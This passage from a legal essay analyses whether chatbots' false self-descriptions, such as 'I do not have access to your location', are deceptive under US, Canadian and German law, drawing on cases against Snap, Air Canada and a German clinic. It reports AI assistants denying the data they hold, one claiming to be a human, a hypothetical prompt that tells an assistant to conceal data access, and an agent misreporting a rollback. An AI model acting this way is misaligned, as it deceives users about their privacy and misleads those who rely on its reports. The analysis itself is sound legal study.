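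In the most unusual passage, Utah treats what My AI said about itself in one conversation as an assurance from Snap, alongside statements that Snap made on its website and to the US Senate. During the Division's investigation, the chatbot told a test account with a stated age of 15 "I'm safe to use" and described itself as "respecting your privacy and keeping our conversations secure". Utah introduces the exchange with "Snap assures users that My AI is safe" and then alleges that these assurances are false and misleading.

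Utah may not need that step to win. Its list of Snap's misrepresentations under the state's consumer-protection statute includes the statement that Snap programs My AI to be safe and to follow the app's rules for users. The list does not include the chatbot's own words, although it is not exhaustive and the earlier paragraphs remain part of Utah's claim. A court could therefore decide the matter on what Snap's staff wrote, without ruling on whether the chatbot's words count as Snap's.

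The quoted sentence is also vaguer than "I have no access to your location", and a court would have to decide what a teenager would take "keeping our conversations secure" to mean. Snap told the ICO that it gives only a few employees access to these conversations, for a short time and with a record of each access. That supports the claim if "secure" means only that Snap restricts employee access. But a teenager might reasonably understand that the conversation stays between them and Snapchat, when Snap also sends the messages to OpenAI and, if they suggest an interest in buying something, to Microsoft. Snap keeps text conversations until the user deletes them or for as long as the account exists.

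Another exchange in the complaint bears more directly on data access. An investigator asked whether My AI remembered how old they were. It replied, "I don't have your age on file," and offered to remember it. But Snap asks for a date of birth at sign-up, told the Senate that it had programmed My AI to consider a user's age group, and told the ICO that it sends OpenAI an age bracket. The model may well have lacked an exact age, but the company had a date of birth on file. Utah uses the exchange only to show that My AI kept chatting after the user claimed to be 12, but it looks like the location denial again, two years later and about different data.

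#### Ghost Mode and OpenAI

Snapchat has a setting called Ghost Mode, which hides a user's location from friends. Utah alleges that My AI continues to receive the location when this setting is on. Snap's support page, which the state quotes, confirms that a location shared with Snapchat "will be shared with My AI, even in Ghost Mode". The dispute is about what users understand. When they turn the setting on, the app tells them that their friends can't see their location. This is accurate, but Utah argues that it leads people to assume all tracking has stopped, and that the page with the full explanation is hard to find. The state adds that Snap makes this assumption more natural by presenting My AI as a friend.

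Utah also alleges that Snap hid OpenAI's role. Snap said in its privacy policy that it does not share "private communications" with service providers, but users' messages to My AI went to OpenAI. According to the state, neither the sign-up page nor the chatbot's pop-ups mention another company, and users can learn of OpenAI's involvement only from a support page. The ICO's decision supports the claim that messages went to OpenAI, since Snap itself described the transfer. It is less certain that Snap misled anyone. Snap could argue that "private communications" means messages between people, and that it disclosed sharing with service providers in general terms. The state's separate privacy claim depends partly on treating OpenAI as a "third party", but the ICO, applying UK law, described OpenAI as Snap's processor.

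The complaint also shows how a plaintiff can use a provider's warnings against a deployer. Utah quotes OpenAI's warning in its GPT-4 technical report that the model is "not fully reliable" and creates new safety challenges, and argues that any company using such models must therefore add safeguards and test them. On this view, OpenAI's warning increased Snap's responsibility. Snap's own warnings may help it less than it hoped, because the Division found that a user could bypass the chatbot's disclaimer by restarting the app.

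Some details, such as My AI's launch date, vary by source. Utah gives May 2023, while the ICO gives February for subscribers and April for everyone else in the UK.

### The rulings so far and OpenAI's position

On 19 June 2025, eleven days before Utah sued, Snap asked a federal court to block the threatened suit. Snap's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argued that the state was trying to impose age checks and content restrictions in violation of the First Amendment. It also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. According to Snap, that protection covered features such as disappearing messages even if the state presented its claims as being about misrepresentation. This argument concerned third-party content and probably would not extend to sentences produced by Snap's own chatbot.

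Judge Jill Parrish dismissed Snap's suit on 24 March 2026 without resolving these questions. She declined to exercise jurisdiction because a federal ruling might unduly interfere with the state case (Bloomberg Law, *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement*, 2026). She also found that Utah had not sued in bad faith and that no extraordinary circumstances justified federal intervention (MLex, *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement*, 2026). The dismissal lets Utah's own suit continue but brings it no closer to a finding that Snap deceived anyone. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims about My AI.

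A second state, West Virginia, made similar allegations when it sued Snap on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) summarises the complaint, which repeats the points about Ghost Mode and OpenAI. The state also alleges that, in reported tests, My AI denied being an AI and claimed to be a real 25-year-old man. Snap lets users write a short personality for the chatbot, so how much that example shows depends partly on what instructions the testers had given it.

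OpenAI is not a defendant in either state's suit over My AI. The FTC named only Snap in its statement, and the ICO addressed its decision to Snap and its UK subsidiary. Authorities have been willing to pursue OpenAI elsewhere. West Virginia joined seven other states in suing it in October 2026, three weeks before suing Snap, according to the News and Sentinel's *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children* (2026). That case concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers directly to the public. Authorities may have pursued Snap over My AI partly because of the available evidence. Investigators can open Snapchat and record what users see, but they can't tell from the app how much OpenAI's training contributed to an answer. Another reason may be that the state suits are broad and mostly concern Snapchat features unrelated to OpenAI.

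## When a chatbot's statement about itself is deceptive in law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices but doesn't define deception. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) drew a test from decades of its own decisions and court rulings. Two commissioners dissented, and the letter doesn't bind judges, but the FTC (2016) has continued to use the test. Individual users can't sue under Section 5, though states have similar laws, such as the consumer-protection statute that Utah is using against Snap.

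Suppose the grocery assistant's input includes the customer's city. The argument that its denial is deceptive goes like this:

1. The answer "I do not have access to your location" is a representation, omission or practice.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.
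4. Therefore the answer is deceptive.

The test for deception depends on the effect on the consumer, not on what the speaker knew or wanted. Bilal Sayyed, who used to run the FTC's policy planning office, describes it as well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception (*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, 2026).

Intent can still help the FTC prove its case. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. A hidden instruction to deny having the location, as in test case B, would be useful evidence. But the same denial could be deceptive even in case A, where nobody wrote anything false.

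The argument also doesn't establish which company must answer for the denial.

### Whether a generated sentence is a claim

Someone could object to the first premise by arguing that a generated sentence isn't anyone's claim, since perhaps nobody at the grocery chain chose its words.

The FTC defines a misrepresentation as any express or implied statement that is contrary to fact, and the definition doesn't mention who chose the words. The first premise also includes practices and omissions, so it could hold even if only people can make statements. The FTC has long held that a product's nature, appearance or intended use can create a false impression, and that a seller who fails to correct it is responsible for the deception. The grocery chain offers a product that answers questions about its own data and gets one wrong.

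The wording also changes from one customer to the next, but so does a salesperson's. In the 1970s *Peacock Buick* case, the FTC found that a car dealer had deceived customers, although the evidence showed that salespeople had misled them only "in some instances". The 1983 letter doesn't set a minimum frequency. A regulator would presumably have an easier case against a denial that a chatbot gives every time, as My AI did when David An questioned it, than against one that appears once in ten thousand conversations.

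The objection is stronger when applied to attribution, because a legal claim needs a defendant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said. But a statement can be false and misleading before anyone decides who is responsible for it.

### What the customer takes it to mean

The denial is false on any ordinary reading if the city was in the model's input, but otherwise a company could defend it as literally true.

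This defence would probably fail if enough customers think "I" refers to the app. When a statement has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. Misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough, even if most people understood the statement correctly.

A regulator may need evidence that customers understand the answer that way. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Collecting such evidence about a chatbot would be fairly cheap, since researchers could show people the exchange and ask whether they think the app has the customer's location.

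When a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. A 14-year-old using Snapchat may not suspect that "I don't know where you are" covers only the model's input, not the company's database.

One objection is that reasonable people know chatbots make mistakes. The FTC doesn't protect consumers from every misunderstanding, and its letter gives the example of a few people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Believing a chatbot's statements about itself might seem similarly naive to someone who knows how poorly models predict their own behaviour.

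I think this comparison is unfair to users. The answer appears under the grocery chain's logo, is written in the first person, and is about the chain's own service. People may know that chatbots get historical dates wrong but not that a model has no access to the permissions on their phone.

Robby Starbuck, an American activist, sued Google for defamation over its AI's statements about him. He alleges, among other things, that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the judge thought it premature to "discount the possibility" that the chatbot's account of itself might be informative. Given the research on models' self-knowledge, the chatbot's word is weak evidence of what Google did, but if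 even a judge would not rule it out, it is hard to call ordinary users unreasonable for taking such statements seriously.

### How a court weighed warnings in Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI won the best-known US ruling on warnings about chatbot errors. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits the firearms news site AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It accurately summarised passages he pasted in, according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). When he gave it a link to the legal complaint, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't retrieve documents. After two more attempts, it produced a summary that falsely said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was invented, and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

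In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. It found that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault, that he had no damages to recover, and that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors.

ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and had no information from the period of the lawsuit, and the court counted these statements among the warnings that gave him reason to doubt the summary. A company that uses *Walters* to defend a false self-description can hardly rely on its assistant's statements about its limits as warnings while arguing that no reasonable person believes what the assistant says about itself. The company could reply that users should believe admissions of weakness and doubt reassurances,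 but "I do not have access to your location" sounds like an admission of weakness and also reassures the user.

The ruling also carries over only in part for other reasons. Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, so the case depended on what one well-informed reader, Riehl, made of a claim about someone else. Deception law protects the audience, most of whom know less about chatbots than he did. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that fault in defamation depends on whether the defendant knew a statement was false, recklessly disregarded the truth or was negligent. The FTC's test for deception doesn't require fault or proof of financial loss, so two of OpenAI's three winning arguments would be unavailable.

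The remaining argument, about warnings, depends heavily on the facts. OpenAI's terms tell users to evaluate output for accuracy. Riehl could do that by comparing the summary with the complaint, but a grocery customer can't evaluate a claim about what reaches the chain's servers. The customer can check the phone's location permission, but that only shows what the app is allowed to collect, not what the assistant receives.

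Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, argues that Walters's case was too weak to reveal much about when AI companies are liable. He adds that if general warnings are enough to defeat defamation claims, such lawsuits have no future. Walters had objected to letting general warnings defeat these claims in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), which compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who starts every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but".

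Such warnings may also lose value. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, suggests that as people trust AI more, it will be harder to assume that they read its output as anything but fact, whatever the disclaimer says. When AI companies make their models more accurate, they also give users more reason to ignore the warning.

### Whether an accurate privacy policy cures a false answer

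An accurate privacy policy may not protect a company much if the assistant contradicts it. The FTC considers the overall impression that a company's words and conduct create, and it has repeatedly found that fine print doesn't correct a misleading message.

*Peacock Buick* is the closest parallel. Customers had signed contracts stating that they didn't need to buy credit life insurance to get a loan. The dealer argued that this ruled out deception. The FTC disagreed, because salespeople had led some customers to ignore what the contracts said. A chatbot that says "I have no access to your location" similarly gives the customer a reason not to read the privacy policy. The parallel is imperfect because the salespeople were deceiving customers to sell them insurance, while the chatbot may be repeating a pattern from its training.

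A disclosure is more likely to correct a misleading statement if people can't avoid reading it. In one case the FTC accepted that the text of an advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because people had to read the text to enter the contest. Snap could make a similar argument about the notice it showed people when they first used My AI. But a user who reads the notice in April and gets a flat denial from My AI in June might reasonably think the settings have changed.

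Customers who read "AI can make mistakes" under a chat box learn that some answers may be wrong, but not which ones. The FTC found a similar problem in advertisements for Listerine. The maker conceded that the mouthwash didn't absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer of them, and the concession did not correct the false message. An assistant that answers "I can't tell what this app shares with me, so check your location settings" would give customers the qualification when they need it.

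### Whether the answer matters to anyone

The legal question is whether the chatbot's denial was likely to affect people's conduct. Evidence that no customer acted differently because of the denial therefore helps the company less than it might seem to. As the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains, the FTC doesn't have to show that a representation deceived any particular consumer.

The conduct doesn't have to be a purchase, either. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters. A customer who believes the assistant's denial that it knows their location might leave a permission switched on, or ask about a medical problem that they would have kept from a service that knew where they were. The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, so it wouldn't need to show that it is sensible to want to hide your city from a grocery chain.

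The FTC normally presumes that express claims are material, though companies can rebut this. It reasons that a company wouldn't promote a claim unless it thought customers cared. This works well for advertisements but less well for a sentence that nobody at the company chose, so a regulator would be wise to have other evidence of materiality. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) makes the related argument that the presumption shouldn't apply to statements companies make under government pressure.

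The customer's question is some evidence of materiality, because somebody who asks "Do you know where I am?" probably cares about the answer, though they may just be curious. A survey could test whether people would change their settings or stop using the app if the answer were yes. The FTC also presumes materiality when the seller knew or should have known that a claim was false, which would cover a deployer that had received months of complaints about the same denial.

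Other self-descriptions vary in how material they are. The Replit agent's false statement about the rollback was plainly material. If a grocery assistant names the wrong model maker, few shoppers would act differently, although a business that has banned a particular supplier might.

When a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, the FTC is more cautious about bringing a case, because sellers who want repeat customers have little reason to mislead them. Sayyed thinks the FTC should take this into account for AI services, many of which are inexpensive and easy to compare. But customers can't easily compare assistants' claims about data access, because any assistant can deny having it and customers can't inspect the servers to check.

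### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech, and prevents the government from policing the accuracy of most of what people say or publish. Szóka and colleagues, who work at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argue that an AI system's answers are usually its developer's non-commercial speech. They say the FTC should no more check a chatbot's answers for bias than an encyclopedia's. They point out that in 2004 the FTC's chairman refused to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", because that would have meant evaluating the news itself. They also rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said it was "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression.

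This is a strong objection to an agency judging whether an answer about history is neutral. It is much weaker against a case over "I do not have access to your location", because a regulator can compare that answer with the text the model received, without deciding which account of the world is correct.

One of TechFreedom's own examples supports the same conclusion. The FTC sued Agora Financial, the publisher of a book about diabetes. A federal court declined to judge the book's medical theories, but it allowed the FTC to challenge an advertisement claiming that the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", when part of it was entirely about diet. That claim described the product's contents, which anyone could check by opening the book.

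A chatbot's self-description appears inside the product, like the book's medical theories, but it describes the product, like the advertisement. To decide whether speech is commercial, the Supreme Court has considered whether it is advertising, whether it refers to a specific product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The location denial refers to a specific product and may keep the customer using it, but it isn't an advertisement in the usual sense. The case for calling it commercial is stronger when the customer is deciding whether to subscribe or share data. No court appears to have ruled on this kind of statement.

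The First Amendment may not protect a chatbot's statement about itself even if the statement isn't commercial speech. Sayyed notes that fraud is one of the traditional exceptions to the strictest First Amendment review, although fraud usually requires proof of intent, which would help in case B more than in case A. He adds that *Moody* did not decide how the First Amendment applies to the training and output of AI models.

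### Section 230

Section 230 protects services from liability for content that other people provide. A chatbot's self-description is usually a new sentence that the service generates, so the law's text fits it poorly. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reported that no court had explicitly extended the protection to generative AI output, and Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't apply.

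Courts have started to consider a related question in advertising cases. In *Bouck v. Meta*, plaintiffs argued that Meta's generative AI tools helped create unlawful advertisements, which would make Meta a creator of that content and remove its protection under Section 230. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports that the court let the case proceed on this theory. The court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts.

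The defence is more likely to succeed when a user supplied the false statement. If a hobbyist's character description contains a false line about memory and the assistant repeats it word for word, the platform can argue that the content came from someone else. That argument would be harder to make about an answer the model composed.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

The FTC has already penalised companies for false marketing claims about AI products. On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a broader theory that a company can deceive users by secretly steering its AI system's answers. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how the law applies when states require companies to alter "truthful outputs". The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments. The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence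 Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and comments closed on 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then recorded that the FTC was processing them. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version, and even a final version would not be binding law.

According to the FTC, companies have marketed their assistants, explicitly or by implication, as aiming to produce the best output that technology and resources allow, so consumers expect answers that serve their own objectives. Under this theory, a company that designs its system to pursue a different objective without telling consumers is likely to deceive them. The FTC's examples are mostly political, such as altering answers to promote "equity" or to avoid liability under a Colorado law on AI. It treats hallucinations differently because they result from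 the technology's limits. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that a company could reduce its risk by disclosing its aims, but not in fine print or its terms of service.

The proposal doesn't name any consumer whom a company has deceived in this way. That alone isn't a serious flaw, because a statement is deceptive in law if it is likely to mislead people. A greater weakness is that the proposal lacks evidence of what people expect. The FTC relied on an Anthropic finding that 8.7% of users check important facts and claims, and presented this as showing that consumers accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues reply that users may just be busy or lazy. Sayyed adds that relying on an answer doesn't show what someone believes about the system's training. A person could trust an assistant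 while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety and tone.

Critics also dispute the standard itself. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. A question about somebody's marriage, for example, may have no single best answer. Sayyed objects that the FTC condemns undisclosed political aims but exempts refusals made for cybersecurity reasons, although both can frustrate what the user wanted. He would limit the theory to things someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or "avoided specified data".

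A prompt that conceals data access would fall within Sayyed's narrower version. Lin and colleagues found one that told an assistant to hide its access to users' information. Someone wrote that instruction deliberately, so the result isn't a hallucination. A customer who asks "Do you know where I am?" has also made their objective unusually clear, and the question has a correct answer. This makes the prompt a better example of deceptive steering than any of the FTC's political ones.

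When the assistant denies having the location, the theory adds little, because the false statement is already enough under the 1983 test. The theory matters more when the assistant avoids saying anything false. Suppose it changes the subject whenever a customer asks about location, while using the customer's city to choose which products to recommend. A regulator could argue that the customer reasonably expected a straight answer and that the company had secretly designed the assistant not to give one. A plain refusal, such as "I can't discuss what data I receive", would be harder to challenge, because the customer would at least know they hadn't been told everything.

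To avoid liability through disclosure, the company would have to make clear that it is prioritising objectives that users didn't request or expect, an FTC condition reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). For this prompt, that would mean telling customers prominently that the assistant uses their location and has instructions not to admit it. Courts give the government more room to require factual statements, such as "This assistant receives your city", than to force companies to describe themselves in contested political terms, which worries both Sayyed and TechFreedom.

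The theory would cover fewer cases than the ordinary test. The FTC might treat the trained habit in case A as a limit of the technology, like hallucinations. The customer could still report the same false answer to a regulator under the 1983 test, where the reason the answer was false doesn't matter.

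## The deployer's responsibility for what its assistant says

Before anyone can be held responsible for the grocery assistant's denial, a court or regulator has to attribute it to a particular company, treating it as that company's statement even though no person wrote it. The obvious candidate is the grocery chain, as the deployer, but the reason for choosing the chain affects what happens when it blames someone else.

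### Four grounds for attribution

The simplest reason to hold the chain responsible for the denial is that it appears in the chain's app under its logo, so customers assume the chain is speaking. But company websites also carry customer reviews and other firms' maps, and few people would treat every word of those as the company's own. The argument is stronger for self-descriptions, because customers expect the chain to know what its own app can access.

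It also seems fair for the chain to be responsible for the assistant's mistakes because it chose the assistant and profits from it. Profit alone doesn't single out the deployer, though, since the provider and the company that rents out the servers earn money from the same replies.

A third argument is that the deployer can often correct the error most easily. Snap updated My AI within days of the press reports about its location denials. But if a model denies having location data in a thousand products, the provider could correct it once for all of them. In test case C, where the model ignores an accurate instruction, the deployer may have no easy correction left. This argument also concerns who should bear the burden of the error, and it doesn't show that the chain said anything.

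The last ground comes from agency law, under which an employer is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers at work. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. They argue that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, so it should also be liable when it uses a machine. However, an agent in law is normally a person who has agreed to act for someone else, and a model can't agree to anything. The analogy could even help the chain avoid liability, because a company can sometimes get out of an employee's promise by showing that the employee had no authority to make it.

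A court could avoid these problems by treating the assistant as a tool the chain uses to speak to customers, like a recorded message. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a recorded message, the denial had no human author.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

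Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the representation negligently.
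4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt's reliance resulted in damages.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's summary, although later accounts often present it as a quotation from the airline.

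Rivers replied that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline is responsible for all the information on it, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Having the correct information on another page did not excuse the airline, because it couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

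He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to ten dollars more than the total Rivers used, so the award was probably slightly too low.)

Lawyers have cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada* far more often than its size would suggest. McKeen (2024), in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow law academics, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Even that step is uncertain, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how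 its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may have been following a script. No model provider took part in the case, and the false statement was about fares, not about the chatbot.

The grocery customer would also struggle to prove the fifth element. Moffatt could cite the price of a ticket, but someone who discusses a private matter after a false denial has usually lost no money. *Moffatt* therefore helps to establish whose statement the denial is, but it gives most users little chance of compensation.

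### The clinic whose chatbot invented specialists

A German ruling from 2026 is closer to the grocery case and much more carefully reasoned. Aesthetify, a beauty clinic, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. On 3 April 2025, someone asked it whether the clinic's two managing directors, known in the German media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, though neither had completed any specialist training. In two further answers, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

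The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic under Germany's unfair-competition law, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association. The clinic said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's web pages and FAQs. Both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications, so apparently nobody had written anything false, as in test case A.

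The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its answers didn't come from any human decision. The court disagreed, relying on a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that drew up contracts from customers' answers. In that case, nobody had approved each contract, but people had decided to offer the software, and the contracts counted as the company's conduct. The judges acknowledged that the contract software used passages written by people and that the chatbot perhaps did not, but they decided that this made no legal difference.

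The court attributed the answers to the clinic because the clinic had put the chatbot into operation and had enough influence over it. The evidence of influence was that, after the complaint, the clinic switched the chatbot off, then added a prompt instruction to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and a filter that removed the German word for "specialist". The argument from easy correction works well here because the correction proves control, though it doesn't prove that the clinic had been careless beforehand. Similarly, US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, but may admit it to prove control if the company disputes having it.

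The clinic also argued that its customers knew AI makes mistakes and would check its answers. The judges knew of no such general expectation. They thought many consumers trust machines more than people, and added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. They cited no survey for this view of consumers, but their point about the clinic is persuasive, because a company that invites customers to ask a chatbot questions is poorly placed to argue that nobody should believe the answers.

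DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that Hamm and *Moffatt* may be early signs of courts holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for their chatbots' statements. Strict liability describes Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where Rivers found a lack of reasonable care. The Hamm judges ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter, without anyone having to prove a loss. Their ruling may not last, because they allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June.

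### Search summaries and an unwanted promise

German courts have also had to decide whether AI summaries in search engines are the search company's own words. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held that they are, and that the company can't rely on the legal protection for firms that merely host other people's content (LG München I, 2026). Heaton reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that a court in Aachen later issued a preliminary injunction against Google over false claims about a senior doctor.

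Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) reached a different result in a trademark case. A perfume company objected to AI summaries that named cheap imitations of its scents. The judges found that the search company had only created the technical conditions for presenting content from other websites. It had not steered the text or made it look like its own commercial communication. Under the EU case law they applied, providing those technical conditions for payment isn't enough, even if the company pursues its own economic interest.

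This reasoning would fit a false self-description badly, though a deployer might borrow it. The trademark test is narrower than the test for misleading consumers. The search summaries also drew on other companies' websites, while the grocery assistant describes the chain's own service to the chain's customer.

The clearest refusal to attribute an AI's words to a company comes from a Chinese court. A user asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave false information about a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held in December 2025 that the chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and that the user couldn't reasonably rely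 on its promise. Neither side appealed the ruling.

This would give the grocery chain only limited help. A binding promise generally requires someone who intends to be bound, or at least appears to, and the court found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to convey that intention. A false description of a product doesn't require it, so a company could reasonably not be bound by a promise it never made and still be responsible when its assistant falsely says "I have no access to your location".

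### Laws against blaming the AI

Utah and California have passed laws that stop companies from using the AI's involvement as an excuse. Utah's rule dates from 2024, and legislators have since moved it and adjusted its cross-references. The current text, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), provides that it "is not a defense to the violation of any statute" enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection that generative AI:

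- "made the violative statement";
- "undertook the violative act"; or
- "was used in furtherance of the violation".

The rule doesn't name deployers or providers, so it covers anyone accused of violating one of those statutes, which include the consumer-protection law behind Utah's suit against Snap. The rule applies to AI that is trained on data, simulates human conversation, and produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight, which describes most wrapped assistants. It doesn't apply to ordinary negligence or contract claims. A separate law, the Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), extends the same idea to libel and slander.

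Utah also has a safe harbour for companies whose assistants clearly disclose, at the start and throughout, that they are AI. It protects companies only from claims that they broke the state's AI-disclosure rules, so it does not cover a company whose assistant says it is AI but misstates what data it has.

California's rule covers more kinds of claims. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers both the provider, which developed the model, and the deployer, which uses it. It applies less clearly when a regulator sues without claiming to have been harmed itself.

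Neither law establishes that a particular company made a false statement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, and found no case in which a defendant had succeeded by blaming an autonomous AI. Business groups worried that the bill would keep out all evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the final text explicitly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". In California, the grocery chain can't defend itself by blaming the AI, but it can still argue that the provider was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable.

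The harder disputes fall to the courts. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that judges may struggle to apply ideas like foreseeability and blame when a system behaves unpredictably. The law firm Baker Botts thinks AB 316 only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway.

### The deployer's best defences

The value of the chain's remaining defences depends on whether the claim requires fault. Negligence requires it, but the FTC's test for deception and injunctions under German unfair-competition law don't.

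In a negligence case, the chain could argue that it couldn't have foreseen the denial. That defence could work for a strange answer to a strange question, but it is weak when a customer asks a location-based shopping assistant, "Do you know where I am?" The Hamm judges held that foreseeability was irrelevant because the breach was the clinic's own. They added that the clinic would have lost even if foreseeability mattered, since it should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and known that the chatbot might invent an answer. They left open whether a company is also responsible for replies that a user provokes with a leading question, such as "You can't see my location, can you?"

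A deployer might instead show that the provider changed the model. If the assistant answered correctly in March and an unannounced update broke it in June, the chain was probably not negligent on the first day of the error. That defence weakens with every complaint the chain ignores, and it is also weaker if the chain chose a model that updates automatically when the provider offered a version that would not change. Under AB 316, the chain could use the update as evidence of the provider's share of the fault. A deception claim that does not require fault could still rest on the false answer the customer received from the chain's app, and the chain would have to try to recover its costs from the provider under their contract.

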